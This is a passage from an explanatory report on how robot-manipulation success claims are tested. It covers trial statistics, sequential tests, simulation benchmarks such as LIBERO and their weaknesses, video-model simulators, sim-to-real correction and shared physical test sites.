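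Discarding trials is the simplest way to raise a reported success rate. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials has a success rate of 80%. If the developer attributes two of the four failures to scene setup errors and discards them, the rate becomes 16 in 18, or 89%. Some trials should be discarded, but people look much harder for a reason when the robot has failed. A log of every trial, including the discarded ones, would let an outsider compute the rate with and without them.

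### How a careful developer runs trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues proposed rules in 2024 to limit this kind of bias. The person who designed the robot's behaviour should write the success rule before the trials, and someone else should score them, because a second reader is more likely to notice ambiguities in the rule. The people who gave the training demonstrations shouldn't run the trials, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well. When a lab compares policies, it should alternate between them in a single session and keep the evaluator from knowing which one is running, which is called blinding.

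They also recommend publishing counts and describing the failures. In one of their examples, two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 trials out of 20, which is no real difference. But in six of its seven failures, the first policy a failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked it up every time but failed six times to put it on the tray, so an engineer would fix the two policies differently.

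Barreiros and colleagues at Toyota applied these rules on a scale that most labs would struggle to afford. They tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many other tasks. They trained a general policy on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on each test task, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on that task alone. The eight physical tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy got 50 trials per task under each set of conditions, and the results cover 1,800 physical trials.

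The team ran the trials in small groups, with one trial per policy in each. The evaluator first arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. The policies then ran in random order, and the evaluator restored the arrangement between trials without knowing which policy came next. Because each group included every policy, any change in the light during the afternoon affected all of them.

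Evaluators filled in a checklist for each trial, with questions such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original verdict on success 2.3% of the time, and with individual checklist answers 6.3% of the time. Those rates are low for human scoring, but even a 2% disagreement over success matters in a test where one failure decides the outcome.

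When results were pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned general policies succeeded more often than the ones trained from scratch. Results for individual tasks were less clear. On five long tasks that the general policy had not seen in its first round of training, 50 trials per policy were enough to establish a difference in success rate on only two tasks and a difference in progress score on four. The difference was clearest for setting a breakfast table. The policy trained from scratch never succeeded at this task, and a general policy outperformed it even when fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations.

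The study also discloses unfavorable results and a coding error, which makes the rest of the paper more credible. Without fine-tuning, the general policy did worse than the single-task policies in ordinary physical trials. After the trials, the team found that the error had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation.

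Even so, 50 trials is a small sample. Barreiros and colleagues note in their summary of the project that this many trials generally gives a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

The study is also a developer's test of its own policies. Blinding stops an evaluator from favouring one policy, but Toyota still chose the tasks and their difficulty. The team aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see, and avoided changes in conditions that would have made many trials fail. These choices make sense for a comparison, but they mean that the success rates don't measure what the robots can do in general. The team warns that the absolute rates depend heavily on how hard it made the tasks. In April 2026 it posted the data behind its figures on the repository Dryad under the same title,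 so outsiders can recheck the statistics, though not the trials.

### What 20 trials can settle

Suppose the company from the dishwasher example, which claimed that its robot succeeds at least nine times in ten, runs 20 trials and gets 18 successes. That is exactly nine in ten, so the company will be tempted to announce that the trials confirmed its claim.

A confidence interval shows why they didn't. With $n$ trials and an observed success rate $\hat p$, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives

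$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 18 successes in 20 this comes to about 70% to 97%. The robot may be excellent, or it may fail three loads in ten. With 9 successes in 10, closer to what robotics papers usually offer, the interval runs from 60% to 98%.

If the robot's true success rate were exactly 90%, it would get 15 or fewer successes in 20 trials only 4.3% of the time. An evaluator working at the 5% level can therefore treat 15 or fewer successes as refuting the 90% claim. A result of 16 doesn't refute it, because a robot that meets the claim would get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time.

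Confirming the claim is harder. The evaluator has to rule out every rate below 90%, including 89%, and a robot just short of the claim will often do well in trials. A robot that makes no mistakes needs 29 successes in 29 trials, because $0.9^{29}$ is about 4.7% while $0.9^{28}$ is still 5.2%. An evaluator who wants to allow some failures has to run more trials and decide how many in advance.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to confirm "at least 90%" | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 95% passes |
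|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% |

The last column shows how hard it can be for an honest company to confirm a true claim. A robot that loads the dishwasher successfully 95% of the time comfortably meets the 90% claim, yet it would fail the 29-trial test more than three times in four. Giving it an 80% chance of passing requires about 180 trials, which could take 90 hours at up to 30 minutes each, plus the time to reset the dishes. A robot that succeeds exactly 90% of the time will hardly ever pass, however many trials it gets, because the test is designed to reject robots that are only slightly worse. A company that wants outsiders to confirm its claim should therefore claim a somewhat lower success rate than it believes its robot achieves.

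Sometimes an evaluator has no particular claim to test and just wants to measure the rate. Abuelsamen recommends about 100 trials for this, which give an interval of plus or minus ten points at worst. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials. (Arkhangelskiy gives about 380 trials for plus or minus five points at a success rate of 70%, but that number fits a rate near 50%. At 70%, the simple formula gives about 323.)

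### Comparing two robots

Developers often claim that a new policy beats an old one, but confirming a small difference takes far more trials than most people would guess. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. Distinguishing 60% from 90% takes only about 32 trials per policy.

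If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70% and each is tested 20 times, the worse policy will score higher about one time in five and tie about one time in ten. A larger measured gap can also be misleading. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and 11 of 17, a gap of almost 19 points. They calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability fell almost to zero.

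Pairing trials, so that both policies start from the same arrangement of objects, can reduce the number needed. An unusually hard arrangement then makes both more likely to fail, and the evaluator can concentrate on the cases where one succeeded and the other failed. By Abuelsamen's calculation, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the policies get different results in 30% of pairs. Without pairing, detecting that difference can take around 97 trials per policy. Abuelsamen acknowledges that the 30% is an assumption, and pairing saves fewer trials if the two policies tend to fail on different arrangements.

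Abuelsamen's proposed protocol requires 942 trials for two policies on three tasks, including a separate test on unfamiliar objects. At one minute per trial, that would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. Nobody has run the protocol yet.

A developer may claim that its training method is better, rather than that one finished policy is. Testing that claim takes several training runs, because training involves randomness and the same method can produce a good policy one week and a worse one the next. More trials of a single policy don't measure this variation. Barreiros and colleagues point out that their intervals cover only the particular checkpoints they tested. This limit does not weaken a capability claim, which is about one named version.

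### Stopping early

Stopping early because the answer looks obvious, for example after a robot fails its first five trials, breaks the error guarantee of an ordinary test. Suppose an evaluator checks the dishwasher results after every trial and declares the claim refuted as soon as they would count as a refutation at the 5% level. If the robot's true success rate is exactly 90%, the evaluator would wrongly refute the claim about 9% of the time over 20 trials, compared with 4.3% if they checked only after the last trial. The error rate rises because each extra check is another chance for an unlucky run of failures to count as a refutation. A developer who keeps running trials until the score looks good benefits from the same effect in the other direction.

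A sequential test solves this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. The classic version compares two specific rates. For the dishwasher these could be 90%, the claimed rate, and 70%, a rate at which the claim would be plainly wrong. The evaluator keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each success adds $\ln(0.7/0.9)\approx-0.25$;
- each failure adds $\ln(0.3/0.1)\approx+1.10$.

The numbers measure how much more likely a result is at one rate than at the other. A failure is three times as likely at 70% as at 90%, so it raises the score a lot. A success is only slightly less likely at 70%, so it takes more than four successes to cancel one failure. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the evaluator stops when the score reaches plus or minus $\ln 19$, about 2.94, and accepts the 90% rate at the lower limit or the 70% rate at the upper limit.

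If the robot fails its first three trials, the score reaches 3.30 and the test ends against the claim; if it succeeds on its first twelve, the score reaches −3.02 and the test ends in the claim's favour. Most tests take longer. For example, a robot that fails only its fifth and tenth trials passes at trial 23. By the usual approximation, the test takes an average of about 23 trials if the true success rate is 90% and 17 if it is 70%. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates needs 41 trials.

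This test needs fewer trials partly because it addresses an easier question. Passing it is good evidence against a true rate of 70%, but it doesn't rule out 85%, so it doesn't confirm "at least 90%" as 29 successes in 29 trials would. A robot with a true rate of 80% would pass roughly 40% of the time. Whoever publishes the result should therefore state both the claimed rate and the alternative, since a company could otherwise choose 50% as the alternative and pass very easily.

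Comparing two policies is harder than testing one claim, because both true success rates are unknown. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed a test for such comparisons, called STEP, which stops after nearly the fewest trials mathematically possible. It uses only whether each trial succeeded or failed.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to progress scores with a test called N-SCORE. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and runs both policies once, which gives progress scores $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ between 0 and 1. The stake is then multiplied by

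$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\xi$, the size of the bet, is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator sets before seeing the scores. If $\xi$ is 0.5, and the new policy finishes the task while the old one gets halfway, the stake grows by a quarter. If the new policy is really no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. So the evaluator can check after every pair of trials, stop when the stake reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

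Snyder and colleagues replayed the Toyota team's records for its five long physical tasks, which had taken 500 trials. STEP, using only success and failure, would have needed 376 trials, and N-SCORE, using progress scores, would have needed 286. On the apple-slicing task, success rates alone didn't distinguish the two policies within 50 trials each, while progress scores did after 29. Neither method could distinguish the policies when the task was installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

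Progress scores can establish more quickly that one policy gets further through a task than another, but they can't confirm that a robot finishes the job nine times in ten. A household that wants its dishwasher loaded will care about how often the robot finishes.

The number of comparisons grows quickly as policies are added, and ranking 15 policies means comparing 105 pairs. The traditional correction splits the allowed risk of error evenly among all the pairs, which leaves so little for each that deciding any of them takes a great many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the risk allowance of each settled pair on to the pairs that are still open, and directs more trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart. On existing records of physical trials, this method needed up to 50% fewer trials than others with the same guarantee. The evaluator can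 stop at any point and publish a partial ranking, in which policies that the data can't separate stay tied.

### Trials in the same home

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials in one home usually aren't. If the racks are an awkward shape or the kitchen is dark, the robot will struggle on every load, and a tenth failure adds little information to the first nine.

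Statisticians measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if two trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With $m$ trials per home, $N$ trials in total carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the company runs 10 trials in each of 10 homes, and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is $1+9\times0.2=2.8$, so the 100 trials are worth about 36. If 90 of them succeed, the interval for the average home widens from 83–94% to roughly 76–96%.

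A correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. With an average success rate of 90%, it means that success rates in individual homes have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The true correlation for household robots is uncertain and probably varies with the chore. Correlations in related measurements can be much higher. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, where a robot moved several objects in each run, the times it took to move objects in the same run had a correlation of about 0.7.

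Running more trials in the same homes soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.2, ten homes can never provide more information than 50 independent trials, however many trials are run in them. Spreading 100 trials over 50 homes, two in each, makes them worth about 83 independent trials. Developers presumably prefer to test in fewer homes because visiting 50 is expensive, but the strength of the evidence for a claim about homes in general depends mostly on how many homes they tested.

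The correction also applies to Figure's home trials, where the robots made 420 attempts in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either side of the 56% success rate. If every home had 14 attempts, and attempts in the same home had a correlation of 0.2, the 420 attempts would give about as much information as 117 independent trials, and the margin would be 9 points. A score of 62% in a similar test wouldn't be enough to show that a rival was better.

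The same reasoning applies to days, operators and individual robots. The shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 after Kress-Gazit's lab was reorganised. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop, because a policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail eight times in a row only about once in 4,400 tries. The interval around the original result fairly summarised the robot's performance before the reorganisation, but no calculation on those 20 trials could have predicted its performance afterwards.

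## Scores in simulation

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. The policy controls the simulated robot just as it would a real one. Changes to a lab don't affect the test, every trial can start from exactly the same scene, the objects never wear out, and the program checks whether the task is complete. If the developer has released its policy, anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the test, so simulation seems well suited to outside checking.

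Much of the field relies on one such test, LIBERO, in which a simulated Franka arm does tasks like putting a wine bottle on a rack. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026. The standard test has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 trials per task, or 2,000 trials in all. Developers normally fine-tune their policies on LIBERO's demonstrations before testing.

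### Rerunning a published score

Outsiders can sometimes reproduce LIBERO scores very closely. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a freely available VLA whose developers had published success rates between 94.5% and 98.4% on the four suites. The rerun used 500 trials per suite, and each success rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the published one.

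A rerun can also produce a wrong score without any warning, which could lead a less careful evaluator to reject an accurate claim. When the same team tested OpenVLA, the older policy that OpenVLA-OFT builds on, it succeeded in only 30% of trials on a suite where its developers had reported 84.7%. The software gave no error message, and the arm's movements looked plausible. The cause was a modified copy of a standard software library, which had the same version number as the original but changed how the policy processed its input. With the original library, the success rate was 85.6%.

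Even a correct rerun may not match the original trial by trial. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT from the same starting scenes on two computers with different processors, and the simulated scenes diverged in all ten tasks. In one task, a tiny difference at the first step had changed the camera images by step 54, the arm's movements by step 58 and the verdict by step 88. An evaluator should therefore compare overall success rates, allowing for the margin of error, rather than individual trials.

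### What a high score is evidence of

Jiang and colleagues checked five popular benchmarks (LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0) for four ways a repeatable score can mislead.

People tend to read a high LIBERO score as a sign that a policy understands instructions and copes with variety, partly because large VLAs top the rankings. To test this, researchers built a deliberately simple policy with 0.09 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. The policy can't read instructions, so it gets a number that identifies the task, which works because LIBERO always uses the same few instructions. It also had no training on other robot data. Its success rates on the four suites ranged from 92.4% to 100%, and three of them were within one percentage point of the best published result.

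The team used the test itself to pick the best of several checkpoints, which inflated the simple policy's score to 97.6%. Its final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, which is still high, and LIBERO's rules let any developer select checkpoints this way.

Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Passing is then no evidence of driving skill, though many who pass can drive well. Similarly, the researchers don't claim that the highest-scoring policies on LIBERO lack general ability.

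Policies vary widely in how much they depend on the exact wording of their instructions. When Li and colleagues reworded LIBERO's instructions, OpenVLA's success on one suite fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. OpenVLA-OFT lost only about a point on that suite, but it lost 10 points on another, where it can't succeed without the instruction. The standard test repeats the training instructions verbatim, so it can't support a claim that a robot understands ordinary requests.

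Record scores on LIBERO are also often too close together to show that one policy is better. Whether a gap could be luck depends on how often the two policies got different results in the same trial, but papers usually publish only averages. Jiang and colleagues therefore considered every set of individual results consistent with the published averages, and counted a gain as provably significant only if all of them passed a significance test at the 5% level. Only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO met this standard.

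Suppose the old record on one suite is 485 successes in 500 trials. By the team's formulas, a new score of 487 can't be significant and a score of 493 must be. A score from 488 to 492 may or may not be significant, depending on the trial-by-trial results. So the other 80% of record claims aren't necessarily due to luck, and developers could settle many of them by publishing whether each trial succeeded or failed.

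CALVIN, which measures the average number of tasks a simulated arm completes in chains of five, has a different weakness. Its standard test always starts the blocks in the same places, although they start anywhere within a range in the training data. When the team drew new starting places from that range and changed nothing else, the average for X-VLA, a recent policy, fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell from 71% to 46%. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks.

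The same thing happened in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot setups. When the blocks in a stacking task stood on other blocks instead of the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 60% to 31%, although its training data included stacked blocks. By contrast, drawing new starting scenes with LIBERO's own generator changed scores by less than a point. Policies evidently haven't memorised LIBERO's particular test scenes, but this is weak reassurance because the generator's scenes are all so similar.

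SimplerEnv also places no limits on training data. Developers usually train on recordings of a real arm, so a high score suggests that a policy can apply its skills in an unfamiliar setting. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 scripted demonstrations inside the simulator for each of four tasks, with objects within a few millimetres of the test positions, and trained a tiny policy on each set. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than X-VLA had reported. The team claims only that the score can't distinguish generalisation from training on nearly the same object positions as the test, not that the tiny policies are better than X-VLA.

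RoboCasa, which simulates kitchen tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0, which tests two-armed robots in varied scenes, did better. (The table leaves out CALVIN because it doesn't use success rates.)

| Benchmark | Simple policy | Best published score | Record claims provably significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four suites | 97.6% | 99.5% | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
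| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% | 73.7% |

The simple policy scored far below the records on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so a high score there at least requires something that policy lacks. Their records are easier to prove significant, partly because fewer teams have reported results, which leaves larger gaps between scores. The team tested the effect of changing starting positions only on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv, so RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 may share that weakness. Developers also cite them far less often than LIBERO.

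### Changed scenes and copied demonstrations

Other researchers had already altered LIBERO's scenes and instructions in late 2025 to test whether models would still score highly. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation, because the training and test tasks are the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven factors, including the camera position, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, which averages about 97% on the original test, scored 69.6% overall and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. Changing the background hardly affected its score.

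Jiang and colleagues object that many of these changes go beyond what the policies were trained on, so a fall may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. The distinction matters for diagnosing the benchmark, but it matters little to a buyer whose robot fails when someone moves the camera.

Newer policies handle altered tasks better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports one that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80% across all 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on the altered versions. Averages like these can still hide complete failures. Across the 22 test settings in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT's success rate ranged from 0% to 96.7%. A run can also count as a success despite a mistake. In an example from *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and got full credit. With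 real crockery, that run might have failed the dishwasher claim's "nothing broken" rule.

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how well a robot could do on LIBERO by copying demonstrations. Their program stores about 137,000 moments from the training demonstrations, each with the movements that followed it. During a trial, it repeatedly finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and carries out a weighted average of their movements. The method requires no policy training and succeeded in 91.7% of trials. It beat three of the nine VLAs in the comparison, though π0.5 reached 97.7%.

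On 420 of the altered scenes from *LIBERO-Plus*, the copying program still succeeded 82.4% of the time, more often than seven of the nine VLAs. Its score also fell less than any of theirs. X-VLA's score, for example, dropped from 94.5% to 64.5%.

Copying seems to be more robust than it sounds, so a policy that relies on it isn't useless. But if copying alone can get 82% on the altered scenes, a similar score doesn't establish that a policy can go beyond its training examples, which is presumably what people wanted the harder test to show. The VLAs' movements also stayed close to the demonstrations. For five of the eight policies that Grachev and colleagues could compare, those movements were closer to what the copying program would have done than new human demonstrations were.

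### Simulators built to predict real results

A simulated score matters to a buyer only if it predicts what happens on a real robot. Researchers check this by testing the same policies in both settings and comparing the scores, usually with the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ has a real score $R_i$ and a simulated score $S_i$, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

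An $r$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, but the simulated and real scores can still differ. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 50%, 70% and 90% in simulation, $r$ is exactly 1, although the simulator overstates every success rate by 30 percentage points.

A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how badly the simulator misorders policies, and its ideal value is zero. For each policy, the evaluator finds the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. If the simulator swaps the 20% and 40% policies, each has a gap of 20 points and the third has none, so the average is about 13 points, or 0.13.

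In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from videos of real ones. A person films a room for a few minutes, software turns the video into a realistic 3D scene, and a physics program handles the collisions. A new scene takes under an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six scenes that the team also set up physically, the correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, with a low of 0.81. The correlation between simulated scores and those from RoboArena, a large comparison on physical robots, was 0.98.

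The team also checked whether LIBERO scores predict performance on a real robot. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, but their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. This is the most direct evidence that a LIBERO score is a weak predictor of real performance.

In PolaRiS, policies trained only on real recordings behaved differently in the simulated scenes, apparently because of small visual differences such as missing shadows, and the rankings became unreliable. Jain and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. A third party can do that only if the developer hands over the policy itself, and the test then measures a slightly altered copy. Jain and colleagues also warn that simulators still model soft objects and complicated contact poorly, and they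 don't regard PolaRiS as a full replacement for real trials.

Other new benchmarks are designed to stop developers from training for the test. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks to test only policies trained entirely on real recordings. The best policy, π0.5, scored 28.0%. It scored 97.7% on LIBERO after fine-tuning on LIBERO demonstrations. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but a buyer who had seen only the LIBERO score would not expect a result as low as 28.0%. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 tasks with separate training and test scenes, and reports a correlation of 0.84 with real results. Its best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. X Square Robot makes robots and policies itself, so independent confirmation of the 0.84 correlation would be useful.

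### Tests inside video models

Another approach replaces the physics program with a video model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. An evaluator can start from an image of a real scene instead of building a 3D copy.

Published correlations between simulated scores and real results are mostly high. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989, *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each. This last test was easier in one respect, because the video model received each policy's full sequence of movements, so the policies never had to react to what the model had generated.

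There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Some studies compare only a few policies. With three policies, a correlation of 0.95 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the real and simulated scores were unrelated (assuming normally distributed scores). A wide spread of abilities also raises the correlation, so a simulator that separates very poor policies from excellent ones will have a high correlation even if it can't distinguish a policy that scores 60% from one that scores 70%. And agreement on old policies may not extend to new ones, which are usually the ones a verifier is interested in. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

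Small technical choices can also change the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared video models on three policies. With a fast setting, some models ranked the older policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots.

Video models also tend to err in the robot's favour. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The paper compared the models with a physics simulator, not real robots, and the line fitted to their predictions gives a success rate of about 9% to a policy that never succeeds. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two models, and both made tasks easier than they were in reality. The ProWorld team reduced the problem by training its model on simulated failures as well as successes. Until such fixes are reliable, a video model is better suited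 to ranking policies than to checking a claimed success rate.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

An evaluator can correct a simulator's bias with a few real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, start from $n$ cases tested both in reality and in simulation, and add $N$ further cases tested only in simulation. If $Y_i$ is the real score in paired case $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated score in the same case, and $g_j$ is the simulated score in extra case $j$, the estimate is

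$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first part is the average simulated score. The second is the average difference between real and simulated scores, which on average cancels the simulator's bias, whether its scores are too high or too low.

For the dishwasher claim, suppose an evaluator simulates 1,000 loads, each in a different home, and the robot succeeds in 92% of them. The evaluator then picks 50 more homes at random, runs one real load in each and simulates the same 50 loads. The robot succeeds in 40 of the real loads and 45 of the simulated ones. The simulator therefore overestimated the success rate by 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 82%. The simulated 92% alone would have seemed to support the claim of nine in ten.

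The precision of the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual loads:

- If it was wrong about five loads, each time showing a success where the real robot failed, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points. The 50 real loads alone would give 11 points, and it would take about 85 of them to match the combined estimate.
- The same totals could come from a simulator that was wrong about 15 loads, with ten false successes and five false failures. The margin would then be about 15 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator.

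The method generally helps only when the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired cases at a time. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores on the same objects had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the team dropped π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

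These correlations are much lower than the 0.9 or more that researchers report for ranking policies, because predicting which objects one policy will drop is harder than predicting which of several policies is best. A simulator could be excellent at ranking policies and still be nearly useless for this correction. An evaluator can test whether it is useful by running some paired trials before paying for thousands of simulated ones.

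Extra simulated trials also eventually stop helping, because the correction depends on a small number of real trials. For π0, going from 5,000 to 50,000 simulated trials barely improved the results of the team's main method.

The guarantee also requires the paired and simulated cases to come from the same population. The team could only approximate this, because its extra simulated objects came from a digital library rather than the collection of real toys. For the dishwasher claim, an evaluator would need simulated kitchens that represent the whole city. If the simulated kitchens were all tidy and modern while the 50 real homes were typical, the correction would be right for typical homes, but the simulated average, and therefore the final estimate, would be too high.

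## Shared test sites, reproducible kits and competitions

Correcting a simulator takes real trials, which require a robot, a kitchen and dirty dishes. If every developer supplies its own setup, outsiders can't tell whether one robot beat another because its policy was better or because its drawer was easier to open. Evaluators can hold the physical conditions fixed in three main ways: developers send their policies to a central site, labs build copies of the same kit, or teams bring their robots to a competition.

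| | Who controls the robot | Who scores | What outsiders can see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central site | The developer's policy, on the site's robot | The site's staff | Usually scores and videos | Robots and staff, which the site pays for |
| Kit | The lab that builds it | Usually the same lab | Whatever the lab releases | About $1,000 for a cheap one, plus the lab's time |
| Competition | Each team, with or without a remote operator | Judges | Rankings, and whatever the audience films | Robots, travel and a venue |

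### Central sites

Researchers have used central test sites before. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier projects that gave researchers remote access to identical robots, the Real Robot Challenge and TOTO ("Train Offline, Test Online").

RoboChallenge, a project of the robotics company Dexmal and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, opened in 2025 with ten robots of four types. Its first benchmark has 30 tabletop tasks, such as watering a plant, folding a dishcloth and plugging in network cables (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, *RoboChallenge*, 2025). Developers can fine-tune their policies on up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, and each policy then gets ten trials per task. The site's staff set up the scenes and score the trials, and the site publishes the videos and the robots' recorded movements.

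One of the tasks is to put three plates into a rack, which is a small part of loading a dishwasher. The best policy, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for that task alone, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. The humanoid tested in Malaysian kitchens did much worse, never managing a plate, but π0.5 had an industrial arm at a fixed table and training demonstrations of the same task. Ten trials also leave a confidence interval from 49% to 94%, so they could not confirm or rule out a claim of 90% success even at that table.

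RoboChallenge lets developers run their policies on their own computers, which receive camera images over the internet and send back movement commands. Developers don't have to get their software working on someone else's machine, but the site can't check what is sending the commands. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that a user could substitute a different model or even a person, and write that they "try to believe in the integrity of the users".

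ArmnetBench users submit a policy packaged with its software, and the site's own workstation runs it. In the first round, the ArmnetBench team itself trained or fine-tuned seven policies on 50 demonstrations for each of 12 tasks, then ran 2,518 trials, about 30 for each policy on each task. It released every trained policy and the recordings. According to *ArmnetBench v0.1*, the parts for a test station cost about $359 with one arm and $477 with two. One operator can supervise three stations, and the team estimates that resetting and scoring took about ten seconds of work per trial, or seven hours for the whole benchmark.

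The low-cost trials were less tightly controlled. The front camera at one station was misaligned for six of the seven policies, which could have lowered their scores there. The trials also had no fixed time limit, so the operator decided when a struggling robot had failed.

AutoEval needs even less human labour because software resets and scores its trials, but it covers only four tasks. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also mentions ManipArena, a 2026 benchmark that focuses on tasks requiring reasoning.

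RoboDojo has stricter publication rules than these sites, and its tasks have proved harder. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots. The tasks included hanging up mugs, inserting a charger and packing a backpack. Each policy was trained on 100 demonstrations per task and had ten trials per task, or 180 in total. π0.5 came first, with a success rate of 12.8% and a progress score of 22.9%.

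Expert operators who teleoperated the same robots under the same constraints succeeded every time. A developer therefore can't blame the grippers or the arms for a low score, because a person could do the job with them. (The operators had over 1,500 hours of practice each and had helped record the demonstrations, so an ordinary person might have done worse.)

Three evaluators score each RoboDojo trial independently, under a double-blind protocol. The site averages their scores and publishes the videos, and developers can appeal a score. For an entry to be verified, the developer must test on all three robots and release the policy, its code and instructions for reproducing the result. Developers who keep their policies private can still use the site, but their results appear separately as unverified. A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard, and no company may fund or run the official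 tests.

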